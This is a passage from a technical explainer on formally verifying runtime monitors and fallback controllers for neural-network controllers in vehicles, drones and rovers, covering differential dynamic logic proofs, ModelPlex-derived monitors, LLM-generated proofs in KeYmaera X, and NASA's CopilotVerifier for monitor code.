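x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B) = x + v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(At²/2 + vt).

The right-hand side grows with t, so within one cycle it is largest at t = T. At that point it equals the left-hand side of the switching rule, which the monitor has just checked to be at most e. The invariant therefore also holds during acceleration, which completes the proof.

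The braking case used only rates of change, not a formula for the vehicle's position over time. This technique is called a differential invariant. For a car on a straight road it is a convenience, since the position formula is simple. But Platzer calls solving the equations first "hopeless" for serious differential equations, and differential invariants still work on many of those.

After these steps, only statements about real numbers remain, and an algorithm can decide those. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so engineers have reason to use fewer of them. Modeling braking realistically, with torque, mass, friction and air resistance, would add five variables to the stop-sign model. Quesel and colleagues instead add one, b, assume only that braking is at least b, and replace B with b in the rule. If the brakes in the running example could guarantee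 only 3 m/s², the monitor would let a vehicle moving at 16 m/s accelerate only at positions up to 29 m, instead of 42.5 m. Quesel and colleagues also prove the rule for a controller that can choose any acceleration between −B and A, as a network with a continuous output would.

A failed proof can help an engineer find the switching rule. In one exercise, Quesel and colleagues let the car accelerate without any test and tried to prove a single round safe. The prover stopped with two goals open. Most of the formulas in them contradicted the starting assumptions, but one was consistent with them and required B to be at least v²/(2(e − x)), which rearranges to the stopping condition x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. This first version of the rule does not yet account for the delay between decisions.

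### A general theorem for the Simplex architecture

Much of this argument applies to any system with a Simplex architecture, not only to cars. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) proved this common part once for all such systems in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*. They used PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover, with an extension called Plaidypvs that adds dL and lets them treat the learned controller as a black box.

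Let α be the plant under the learned controller, β the plant under the fallback controller, M the switching rule and S the safety property. The whole system is

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

where ¬ means "not" and m(α) is the monitored version of α. It runs α in stretches of at most T seconds and tests M before each one. M can therefore become false during a stretch and stay unnoticed until the next test.

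The user also chooses a handover condition G, which describes the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. If the user proves three obligations, the theorem guarantees that S holds after every run. In the braking example, the invariant can serve as both S and G, and each obligation then matches a step of the proof above.

| Obligation | In symbols | In the braking example |
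|---|---|---|
| The start is safe, and either M or G holds there | Init → S ∧ (M ∨ G) | The vehicle can stop in time at the start |
| Monitored running of the untrusted system stays safe, and ends where it may continue or the fallback controller can take over | S → [m(α)] (S ∧ (M ∨ G)) | The switching rule secures the invariant for one cycle of acceleration |
| From a handover state, the fallback controller stays safe however often it runs | G → [β*] S | Braking leaves x + v²/(2B) unchanged |

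When a design fails, it usually fails the obligation about monitored running. The first switching rule would fail this obligation, because a full second of acceleration could end in a state where neither M nor G holds.

The theorem is a machine-checked version, for continuous motion, of the argument that a plant in its recoverable region stays there. With it, the designer of a new system doesn't have to prove again that the switching works as a whole. The designer still has to find G, which takes the same insight as finding the invariant.

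### How proofs exposed limits on the time between checks

The NASA team first tried the theorem on a vehicle approaching a wall at position W, which had to stop at least a distance D short of it. A black-box controller could accelerate at up to A, and the fallback controller braked at A. Slagel and colleagues report that the attempt to prove this was crucial in discovering a limit on the time between checks:

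T ≤ √((W − D)/A).

The limit follows from the distance the vehicle needs to stop. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at A for T seconds covers AT²/2, and braking at the same rate takes the same distance again, for a total of AT². With 100 m available and A = 4 m/s², the monitor must check at least every 5 seconds. If it checked every 6 seconds, the vehicle could travel 144 m before stopping.

The repaired braking rule needs no separate limit on the cycle time T, because the inequality already includes it. A long cycle leaves the vehicle safe but useless. If the cycle is longer than about 8.2 seconds, the monitor would refuse even the first proposal to accelerate from rest at 0 m.

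Slagel, White and colleagues then turned to three drone examples in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024). In one, a drone under black-box control follows another and must not come too close. The follower's fallback controller slows it to a minimum speed. This proof also required that the time between checks not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum.

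In another example, an AI system flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular zone. The AI system has control in an inner circle, and the fallback controller takes over in the surrounding ring. The fallback controller turns the aircraft anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. To keep the aircraft inside the zone, the ring must be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus the diameter of the turn. For an aircraft with a top speed of 20 m/s that turns at 0.2 radians per second, with a check every half second, the required width is 10 m + 200 m = 210 m. More frequent checks would narrow the ring by at most 10 m, so an engineer who wanted a smaller zone would need a slower aircraft or one with a higher turn rate.

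The inner circle also has a minimum size. If it is too small, the aircraft's turning circle can enclose the centre, and the aircraft would then keep circling without ever facing the point it is supposed to fly to. Slagel and colleagues rule this out by requiring the inner radius to exceed 2(Vx + Vy)/ω, where Vx and Vy are the speed limits along the two axes and ω is the turn rate.

### Handing control back to the network

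A fallback controller that never gives up control keeps the plant safe but usually leaves the task unfinished. In the braking example, the learned controller regains control as soon as the switching rule is true again. After the repaired monitor blocks acceleration at 64 m and 16 m/s, the rule does not become true again until the vehicle stops four seconds later.

The basic NASA theorem allows the fallback controller to run for any length of time, so it does not specify when control returns. A second version adds a condition N, under which the fallback controller stays in charge. This version also requires a proof of ¬N → M, which ensures that the switching rule is true whenever the fallback controller stops. Without this requirement, the system could reach a state in which neither controller is allowed to run.

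These obligations show that returning control is safe, but not that it ever happens. Slagel and colleagues prove a separate rule for that, which requires the user to show both ¬N → M and ¬M → ⟨m(β)⟩M. The second condition means that from any state where the switching rule is false, some run of the monitored fallback controller makes it true again. In general, this is a weak guarantee, since other runs might never make the rule true.

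It is enough in the third drone example, where the proof only has to pick a late enough moment. A drone meets an intruder head-on, perhaps while delivering a package between tall buildings. The fallback controller keeps the drone's forward speed and moves it sideways, and the two must always be more than D apart either along the route or across it. Once the intruder is more than D behind, the learned controller takes over again. The manoeuvre must start while the aircraft are still at least

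D + 2Vmax(T + √(2D/A))

apart. Two aircraft at top speed approach each other at 2Vmax. The monitor may take T seconds to notice the intruder, and moving D sideways at acceleration A takes √(2D/A) seconds. With D = 10 m, A = 5 m/s², a top speed of 10 m/s and a check every half second, the drone has to start moving aside at 60 m.

Phan and colleagues proposed two conditions for returning control to the network in the Neural Simplex Architecture (2019). The first is met if the monitor would not have to intervene during a simulation of the network and the plant over a number of steps. The second is met if the plant is far enough from the states where the monitor would intervene.

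The simulated rover used the distance condition. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback controller took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. It returned control to the network only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The gap between these two distances prevents the controllers from alternating every fraction of a second. Its exact size does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking every action after the network returns.

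While the fallback controller drove the rover, the network kept proposing actions, which the rover did not carry out. A simulator computed where each action would have led, and the network trained on the results, with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions. The fallback controller took over in 456 of the rover's 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a monitor.

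| Outcome of 1,000 test runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Even three million more samples of ordinary training helped much less, presumably because the retraining focused on situations that the network had handled badly. But the obstacles always stayed in the same places, so these figures apply to only one course. The researchers also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, deliberately starting with a poorly trained network. The fallback controller, which turns off the insulin pump, took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

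Eight failures in 1,000 runs would still be far too many for a rover without a monitor. Later work reduced the computation needed for retraining. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, the preferred method is to train the network on the actions the fallback controller actually takes, which requires no simulation.

### What the generality costs

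The proof of the braking rule holds for every positive A, B and T. If the manufacturer fits new brakes, an engineer puts the new value of B into the rule and the proof still applies. With a model checker, the engineer would have to run the search again, which is quick for 399 states. The proof has a greater advantage when the parameters vary between vehicles or when there are too many states to search.

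No program can settle every safety question about systems that mix decisions with continuous motion, so each kind of tool has limits. Quesel and colleagues recommend fully automatic tools where the model is simple enough, for example if its only continuous variables are clocks. Other automatic tools accept complicated motion but check only a limited time ahead. Theorem provers accept complicated motion, symbolic parameters and unlimited time, but they usually need a person to guide the proof where the automatic search gets stuck.

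Writing these proofs can take an enormous amount of work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites two software proofs from before the recent advances in AI. The seL4 operating system kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the proofs that the code is correct have about 165,000. The CompCert compiler has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler code. Changes also take a lot of work. After the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, they needed about a person-year to prove it correct again. A switching rule is much smaller than either program, but its proof also involves differential equations. Kabra, Laurent and their co-authors mention that the proof for a nuclear power plant's cooling system took an expert three days.

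### Proofs written by language models

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) includes that cooling system as one of five test cases. The others include a train with air brakes and a chemical reaction that must stay within safe temperatures. KeYmaera X, the main theorem prover for dL, could not prove any of the five with its own automation. The researchers had the language model GPT-5 write the proofs instead.

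The model analyzes the problem and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, the model reads the output, summarizes what it has learned and tries again. It proved all five cases, each within a budget of $24. For the cooling system, it found a proof in under an hour for about $7. When the model received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of the summaries, it proved only two of the five cases.

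Nobody has to trust the language model for this, because KeYmaera X checks every step of the finished proof. The check relies on the correctness of KeYmaera X's core, which has fewer than 2,000 lines of code according to Platzer, and on outside programs for arithmetic.

Proofs about ordinary software have become easier to produce in the same way. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that earlier automatic systems proved 12% to 48% of the theorems they attempted, on various test sets. Its own method gives a whole theorem to an off-the-shelf coding agent without prescribing how to write the proof. By October 2026, *RAIN* (2026), a system built for the prover Rocq, had proved over 90% of the theorems in a collection published after its language model was released, so the model could not have memorized the proofs. Donaldson expects that verification projects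 that once took exceptional effort may soon become mainstream.

If so, the main argument against theorem proving for a monitor, that it takes expert labour, is much weaker. A team that can write down its model and its claim in dL can now reasonably ask a language model for the proof before hiring a specialist. The team still has to get the model and the claim right. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) identifies writing specifications as one of the two main bottlenecks of verification. In one large mathematics project, expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key theorem in a form the prover could read.

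Language models can also do part of this work. Kabra and colleagues had GPT-5 search for control envelopes, which are sets of actions proved safe in each state. People supplied a model of the system, the goal and an informal description of the strategy they wanted. GPT-5 had to find the permitted actions and the starting conditions they require, and it succeeded in four of the five cases. For one problem, a variant without the initial planning step produced a solution that was safe, and therefore fully verified, but was not the one the user had described.

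A proof can also succeed because the model is wrong. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that must never exceed a speed limit. Its controller accelerates until the car reaches the limit and then stops accelerating. In the model, motion can continue only while the speed is at or below the limit. The prover accepts the safety claim for this controller, but also for one that always accelerates, because the model contains no run in which a car exceeds the limit. If the model is changed to let the car exceed the limit, the original controller still passes and the one that always accelerates fails. Anyone who receives a finished proof from a language model can try the same test by substituting an obviously dangerous controller and checking whether the proof still succeeds.

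## Deriving the monitor from the proof and testing the network against it

A real vehicle can behave differently from the model used in a dL proof. Its software may issue a command that the model does not include, or its brakes may be weaker than in the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a proved dL model into an arithmetic test on measured values. As long as the vehicle passes the test, its behaviour agrees with the model and the safety proof applies.

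### From the model to an arithmetic test

A useful test has to detect a departure from the model while the invariant, x + v²/8 ≤ 100, still holds, because a vehicle that breaks the invariant can no longer stop in time. Testing the safety property itself, x ≤ 100, would detect the problem even later, after the vehicle has passed 100 m.

ModelPlex compares two successive readings. Let x and v be the position and speed at one reading, and x⁺ and v⁺ the values at the next. Similarly, a⁺ is the acceleration the controller chose and t⁺ is the time since it chose it. The readings agree with the model if at least one run of the model leads from the first to the second. In dL, this is

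⟨Ctrl; Plant⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺ ∧ t = t⁺).

This formula contains free choices and differential equations, so a vehicle's computer can't evaluate it quickly. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies the formula in advance, one construct at a time.

| Part of the model | What it becomes in the test |
|---|---|
| α ∪ β | The condition for α or the condition for β |
| ?Q | Q must be true |
| x := c | c takes the place of x |
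| x′ = f(x) & Q | The new values must match the solution of the equation after some time, and Q must be true throughout |

The prover fills in unknown quantities, such as the duration of the motion, with the measured values. It also drops every condition it can prove always holds. The remaining conditions form the monitor, which the vehicle evaluates with real numbers while it drives.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the vehicle starts in a permitted initial state and every pair of successive readings passes the monitor, then every reading satisfies the safety property. Each passing pair is a step that the model allows, so the whole sequence is a run of the model, and the safety proof covers all such runs. KeYmaera X also produces a proof for each monitor it derives.

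The monitors in Mitsch and Platzer's case studies are small. Those that check a controller's commands contain 78 operators for a cruise control, 108 for a robot that avoids obstacles and 163 for a system that obeys variable speed limits. KeYmaera X derived each of them in 2 to 23 seconds with the faster of two methods.

### The two monitors for the braking vehicle

A controller monitor checks the command before it reaches the motor or the brakes. For the braking example, it comes from the Ctrl part of the model and accepts a proposed acceleration a⁺ if

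(a⁺ = 2 and x + v + 1 + (v + 2)²/8 ≤ 100) or a⁺ = −4 or (a⁺ = 0 and v = 0).

The first part is the repaired switching rule, which the prover has now extracted from the model.

The monitor also rejects commands that are not in the model, such as accelerating at 3 m/s² or coasting at 10 m/s. Coasting would be harmless near the start of the track, but the proof does not cover it. To allow it, an engineer would have to add it to the model and prove the claim again.

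A model monitor checks the motion as well. It requires the condition above and also

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ 1, v ≥ 0, v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ≥ 0, and x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺(t⁺)²/2.

For example, a vehicle that starts at 64 m, moving at 16 m/s, and brakes at 4 m/s² for one second should end up at 78 m, moving at 12 m/s. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², it ends up at 78.5 m, moving at 13 m/s, and the test fails.

Such conditions are easy to get wrong by hand. The model sets the clock with t := 0, but the clock then runs during the motion, so a monitor that requires t⁺ = 0 is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer give this as one of the mistakes that deriving the monitor by proof prevents.

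A derived monitor can still raise false alarms. ModelPlex keeps the test simple by allowing only one round of control and motion between readings. If the vehicle brakes from 2 m/s, it stops after half a second and then stands still, which is two rounds in the model. A reading at the end of the full second would fail the test, although nothing is wrong. The engineer could avoid this by taking an extra reading when the vehicle stops.

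### Why a failed model check can come too late

The controller monitor rejects a command before it affects the vehicle. The fallback controller's command replaces it, and the invariant still holds. A departure from the model, however, shows up only in the measured motion, after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback controller would preserve the invariant if it took over at the start of the departure, but the monitor detects the departure only at the next reading.

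In the braking example, suppose the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s². The network accelerates for eight seconds without braking, so every reading fits the model. At 64 m and 16 m/s, the controller monitor blocks further acceleration and the vehicle brakes. One second later, the model monitor raises the alarm because the vehicle is moving at 13 m/s instead of the predicted 12 m/s. This is the first reading that could reveal the fault, but the alarm cannot prevent the violation because the fallback controller is already braking as hard as it can. The vehicle will come to rest at about 106.7 m.

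A small departure from the model may leave enough room to recover. Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank whose controller sets the flow every two seconds and must not let the tank overflow. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor replaced an unsafe command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, extra water flowed in at 0.05 units per second. A monitor that checked only the commands would have missed the extra water, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and draining kept the tank from overflowing.

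ModelPlex also includes a prediction monitor, which rejects a command if a deviation from the model within a known limit could break the invariant before the next check. The limit is necessary because no monitor can guarantee safety if the vehicle can deviate from the model by any amount.

In the braking example, predicting one cycle ahead is not enough if the brakes are always weak. Suppose the actual acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s². At 49 m and 14 m/s, one second of acceleration could at worst take the vehicle to 64.25 m and 16.5 m/s. Full braking from there would stop it at 98.3 m, so the prediction monitor accepts the acceleration. If the vehicle then reaches 64 m and 16 m/s but brakes at only 3.5 m/s², it stops at 100.6 m. The model has to include the weak braking from the start, so that the invariant allows for it.

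### Noisy and missing measurements

The model monitor above requires exact equality, so on a real vehicle the slightest error in a sensor or brake would set it off. The 2018 extension adds these errors to the model and limits their size. The monitor then tests whether some error within the limits explains the readings.

In the model, the vehicle's actual acceleration under braking can differ from the commanded acceleration by up to a fixed amount. The vehicle cannot measure its actual acceleration directly, but it can be calculated from the change in speed. If the limit is 0.5 m/s², a vehicle commanded to brake at 4 m/s² for one second from 16 m/s may end at any speed from 11.5 to 12.5 m/s. The distance it travels must match the same acceleration, so a vehicle that ends at 12.5 m/s must have travelled 14.25 m.

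To account for sensor error, the monitor tests whether some true value near the first reading could have led to some true value near the second. This guarantees safety only if the controller's choices are safe for every true value the reading allows and the sensor's error never exceeds the stated limit.

Mitsch and Platzer point out that comparing only two successive readings at a time can miss a slow drift. Their example is an aircraft that must avoid another flying at constant speed. If the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.1, two successive readings can differ by up to 0.2 without a fault. Readings of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 would therefore pass, although no constant speed is within 0.1 of all three.

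Their remedy is a rolling monitor, which keeps the range of true values consistent with all the readings so far. The first reading allows speeds from 0.40 to 0.60. The second allows 0.55 to 0.75, which leaves 0.55 to 0.60. The third allows 0.70 to 0.90. No speed fits all three readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor stores only the two ends of the range instead of the whole history. When the sensor is working, the range usually narrows over time, so the controller can act less cautiously.

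In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly, even when the actuators were imprecise. Noisy sensors made the monitors less accurate and could make them much larger. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the monitor's formula grew to 10,980 operators because its simplification timed out.

### Shields that adapt as data arrive

If the model allows for the weakest possible brakes, the monitor stays cautious even when the vehicle's brakes turn out to be good. Feng and colleagues designed shields that become more permissive as the vehicle gathers data about itself. Their shield for a train assumes that a command u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ measures how strongly the train responds to commands and φ is a constant disturbance. The shield uses lower and upper bounds on θ and an upper bound on φ because neither value is known exactly.

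The shield uses the worst case that these bounds allow. If the lower bound on θ is θ₁ and the upper bound on φ is φ₂, the train can always brake at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₂. Tighter bounds would have the following effect on the vehicle in the braking example at 10 m/s.

| What the shield knows | Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Strongest acceleration (m/s²) | Last position where it accepts full acceleration (m) |
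|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.75 to 1.25, φ at most 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| θ from 0.95 to 1.05, φ at most 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 68.8 |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 71.0 |

The bounds are symbols in the proof, as A, B and T were in the proof of the braking rule, so nobody has to redo the proof when their values change while the train is running. The proof must also show that tighter bounds never make the invariant stricter. Otherwise, new information that tightens the bounds could change the shield's classification of the train's state from safe to unsafe.

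The new bounds come from noisy measurements of the acceleration. To estimate θ, the shield takes measurements under different commands and divides the difference in acceleration by the difference in command. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the shield may be wrong with a probability of one in a million. A bound based on one measurement of a fixed quantity then needs a margin of about 2.4 m/s², which is useless for a train that brakes at 4 m/s². Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the noise enough to lower the margin to 0.24 m/s².

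Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong, so the final guarantee is probabilistic. The designer sets a maximum total chance of failure, such as one in a million, and every estimate uses up part of it. When too little remains, the shield skips the estimate and keeps its old bounds.

A learned program can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must do so without access to the measured values. Otherwise, it might take many measurements and keep only the one that permits the fastest driving. For a similar reason, the shield cannot use the same measurement in more than one control cycle.

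In another example, the train runs on a track whose slope is unknown and varies. The designer supplies a limit on how quickly the slope's effect can change along the track. A measurement at one position then also bounds the effect at nearby positions, with a margin that grows with distance. Feng and colleagues demonstrate the framework on four case studies and have agents learn how to use their safety budget.

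The guarantee depends on the assumed form of the uncertainty. The first train model uses the same θ and φ for acceleration and braking, so the shield can estimate braking performance from measurements taken during acceleration. This assumption is false if the motor follows commands exactly but the brakes are weak. Those measurements would then make the shield's estimate of the brakes more confident than it should be, and the safety budget would not account for this.

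Platzer describes another approach that starts with a list of possible models. The monitor accepts only actions that are safe in all of them, and discards a model when its predictions turn out wrong. The controller can also plan experiments to tell the models apart. In the braking example, with possible braking rates of 3 and 4 m/s², a vehicle moving at 4 m/s could brake for one second early on. It would slow to 1 m/s with the weaker brakes and stop with the stronger ones. This would reveal weak brakes long before the vehicle had to rely on them. The method fails if none of the listed models is right.

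### Checking a network before it drives

All these monitors check a network's commands one at a time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead check in advance whether a given network would ever propose a command that the monitor refuses. They start from a control envelope that someone has proved safe in dL. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a controller monitor, and their method, VerSAILLE, turns the monitor into a specification for the network:

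Invariant → Monitor accepts the network's command.

For the braking example, a verifier would have to show that at every position x and speed v with v ≥ 0 and x + v²/8 ≤ 100, the network proposes acceleration only if the repaired switching rule allows it. The verifier can ignore states outside this invariant because the vehicle cannot reach them under the envelope.

If the network passes, its commands always stay within the envelope, so the vehicle is safe for unlimited time without a controller monitor. The verifier only has to analyze a single decision by the network, because the dL proof covers repeated decisions. This avoids the overestimates that accumulate when tools analyze the network and the plant together.

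The specification contains the square of the speed, but efficient network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which approximates the specification with linear conditions, splits it into simple queries and passes these to an ordinary verifier. Between 16 and 18 m/s, for example, the straight line 4.25v − 36 overestimates v²/8 by at most 0.125 m. An approximation can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic uses exact arithmetic to check the regions where counterexamples occur. For networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, the method is complete, meaning that in principle it always finds either a proof or a real counterexample.

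Teuber and colleagues applied their tool to adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty and airborne collision avoidance. The collision-avoidance networks advise an aircraft when to climb or descend. For some scenarios, the tool proved the networks safe for unlimited time. For others, it found them unsafe and listed all the regions of states where they gave the wrong advice. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or to build a fallback controller for those regions.

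Separating the envelope from the controller also helps with systems that are not neural networks. ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks up its decisions in a large table. According to Platzer, writing the table into a dL model would have produced about half a trillion cases. The verification team therefore proved a general envelope and compared the table with it separately.

A network can fail this check and still be safe in use, because the verifier considers every state in the invariant, including states the network would never steer the vehicle into. Both highway networks that Prebet and colleagues checked failed in more than 10,000 regions, yet the second drove 1,000 test runs without a crash. The failed check shows where a monitor would have to intervene, but not how often the vehicle reaches those regions.

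### Choosing between the two checks

A runtime monitor works with any network, even one too large to verify. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* for robots that drive from one waypoint to the next. However, a poor network may trigger the monitor so often that the fallback controller does most of the driving.

Training with the monitor in place can reduce these interventions. Platzer notes that adding a monitor after training changes the network's environment, which can make the network perform worse. If the monitor is active during training, the network learns which commands the monitor rejects, and it learns faster because it gets feedback on bad commands without having to crash first. It may also come to rely on the monitor, as the inverted-pendulum networks did.

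An offline check shows before deployment whether the controller monitor will ever intervene. But engineers have to repeat the check after every retraining, and it may take too long for a large network. It also doesn't test the brakes. A network that passes a check that assumes braking at 4 m/s² can still drive past 100 m if the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s². Engineers can therefore remove the controller monitor after a successful check, but they still need the model monitor.

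The runtime monitor is the better choice for a network that changes often. An offline check is most worthwhile for a small network with fixed weights, especially where an unnecessary intervention would be dangerous. If the check fails in only a few regions, engineers can combine the two by keeping the monitor for safety and retraining the network on those regions so that the monitor intervenes less.

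## Proving that the monitor's code matches its specification

The switching rule proved in KeYmaera X is a formula about real numbers, but the vehicle's computer runs a program, and an error in that program can make the vehicle unsafe despite the proof. Suppose a C program stores the vehicle's speed as a whole number and computes the last term of the repaired rule as (v + 2) * (v + 2) / 8. When C divides one whole number by another, it drops the remainder, so for a stationary vehicle this term is 0 instead of 0.5. At 99 m, the correct rule gives 100.5 and forbids acceleration. The program gets 100 and allows the vehicle to accelerate, and the vehicle comes to rest at 100.5 m.

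Engineers can avoid such slips by using a compiler to generate the code from the specification, but the compiler may also contain bugs.

### Three ways to rule out a compiler error

Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, distinguish three approaches to proving that generated code is correct.

| Approach | Work done once | Work for each monitor |
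|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Prove that the compiler translates every specification correctly | None |
| Proof-carrying code | Make the compiler write checkable annotations into its output | Check the annotations |
| Translation validation | Write a tool that compares a specification with its compiled code | Run the comparison |

A verified compiler gives the most general result, but it takes a lot of work to build. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took several people many years. Translation validation requires no proof about the compiler. It compares each monitor's code with its specification, and the comparison fails if a compiler bug affects that monitor.

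Scott and colleagues had a limited budget to provide assurance for a compiler that NASA already used, so they chose translation validation. They built their tool, CopilotVerifier, in just under a year. It has fewer than 2,000 lines of code because it relies mostly on existing tools.

### Matching a specification with its C code

Copilot is a language for writing monitors, and NASA uses it on experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot specification describes streams, which are endless sequences with one value per time step. In a thermostat example, the specification averages the last five temperatures. It calls the function heaton when the average is below 18 °C and the function heatoff when the average is above 21 °C.

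The C program that Copilot generates can't store an endless sequence, so it keeps the latest five temperatures in a ring buffer, an array of five slots with an index that marks the oldest value. At each step, the program overwrites the oldest value with the new one and moves the index forward one slot, returning to the start after the last slot. All five slots start at 19.5 °C. If the first two readings are 38.2 and 5.9 °C, the specification's sequence and the program's buffer change as follows.

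| Steps taken | Last five values of the stream | Array in the C program | Index | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 1 | 23.2 |
| 2 | 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2, 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 2 | 20.5 |

The stream and the array look different after the first step, but they agree if one reads the array from the index onwards and wraps round at the end. In general, a stream s at time n matches a buffer of length k if

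s[n + i] = buffer[(index + i) mod k] for every i from 0 to k − 1.

CopilotVerifier uses this definition to prove a bisimulation, which means that the specification and the program start in matching states, and that whenever they receive the same input in matching states, they take the same visible actions (here, calls to heaton and heatoff) and end the step in matching states. "The two states match" is an inductive invariant of the specification and program running side by side, so the tool only has to check the start and one arbitrary step.

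For the thermostat, checking the initial state takes five small proofs, one for each 19.5 in the buffer. To check the step, the tool replaces the stored temperatures and the new reading with symbols, runs both programs for one step, and gives the resulting formulas to a solver. This produces 44 goals. Ten concern the values in the buffer, and 30 require that the program never reads or writes outside the array. The last four require that both programs call heaton and heatoff under the same conditions and with the same arguments.

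Some operations can fail, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store. By default, the proof fails if any operation in the C program could fail. Another mode allows a possible failure if the specification fails on the same inputs. That mode is useful for testing the compiler, but a monitor that guards a vehicle's brakes needs the default, because the other mode allows monitors that can crash.

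### What the comparison found

Scott and colleagues ran the tool on examples from Copilot's own test suite and found bugs in the compiler, of which they list eight. Two involved unsafe memory access, including a program that read past the end of a buffer. Four involved incorrect C code, and in two cases an operation had different meanings in Copilot and in C. For example, the sign function should return 0 for the input 0, but the C version returned 1. A monitor that used it to tell which way a vehicle was moving would have treated a stationary vehicle as moving forward. Copilot's developers have fixed all eight. Random testing might have found some of the bugs, but Scott and colleagues think it would probably have missed some of the memory errors.

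They also verified a monitor that raises an alarm when a drone is, or soon will be, too close to another aircraft both horizontally and vertically. The calculation uses only current positions and speeds, so the C program needs no ring buffer, and the only nontrivial goal is to prove that the program raises the alarm exactly when the specification requires it. The formula is large, but the solver proved it in less than a second.

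NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified in this way on drones. The monitors warned in advance of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team's case for flying them included the proofs of the C code, measurements of time and memory use, and randomized tests for crashes. The bisimulation doesn't cover timing, and a correct warning may be useless if it arrives late.

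### What the proof takes for granted

CopilotVerifier analyzes the C code after the Clang compiler has translated it into a simpler intermediate language, so a bug in Clang could invalidate the proof. An error in the tool's description of the intermediate language or of Copilot could also invalidate it. According to the documentation for Galois' *copilot-verifier* (2025), the only effective safeguard against errors in the description of Copilot is to compare it by hand with the intended meaning.

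The tool always runs Clang at its lowest optimization level. At higher levels, Clang replaces an array of length one with an ordinary variable, and the tool can no longer find the buffer it needs to compare. Engineers may still optimize the version they install on the aircraft, but the proof then applies only if Clang optimizes correctly. Compiling with CompCert would remove much of this dependence on Clang. When Copilot's developers tried it, CompCert did not support many of the processors their users needed, although it has since added more.

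Another limitation is that solvers work poorly with floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, and often can't handle functions such as sine at all. CopilotVerifier therefore treats each floating-point operation as an unknown function. If the specification and the program apply the same function to the same values, the results must be equal, whatever the function is. This is why the solver checked the aircraft monitor so quickly.

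The method can raise false alarms. If a specification divides 150 by 255, Clang may calculate the quotient in advance and put 0.588 into the program. The solver treats division as an unknown function and can't show that it gives 0.588 for these inputs, so the proof fails even though the program is correct. According to the *Changelog for copilot-verifier-4.6* (2025), the developers added an option in March 2025 that gives floating-point operations their standard meaning. But the tool aborts in this mode if the specification contains a function such as sine.

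The user sometimes has to supply an invariant as well. In one example, a stream alternates between 1 and 0, and the program uses its value to pick an entry from a list of two. The lookup is always safe, but the proof covers an arbitrary step, in which the buffer might contain a 7. Induction failed on "x is at most 100" for the same reason. The user can state that the value is always less than 2. The tool then assumes this without proving it, so the proof may be worthless if the statement is false.

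Finally, the proof assumes that the functions the monitor calls, such as `heaton`, don't overwrite the monitor's memory. Whoever writes those functions has to ensure this.

CopilotVerifier is still under development. It became part of the main Copilot project in July 2025, and version 4.6 followed in November. Scott and colleagues plan to connect it to Ogma, a NASA tool that generates complete monitoring applications, so that each application comes with evidence for auditors.

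### Rounding near the switching boundary

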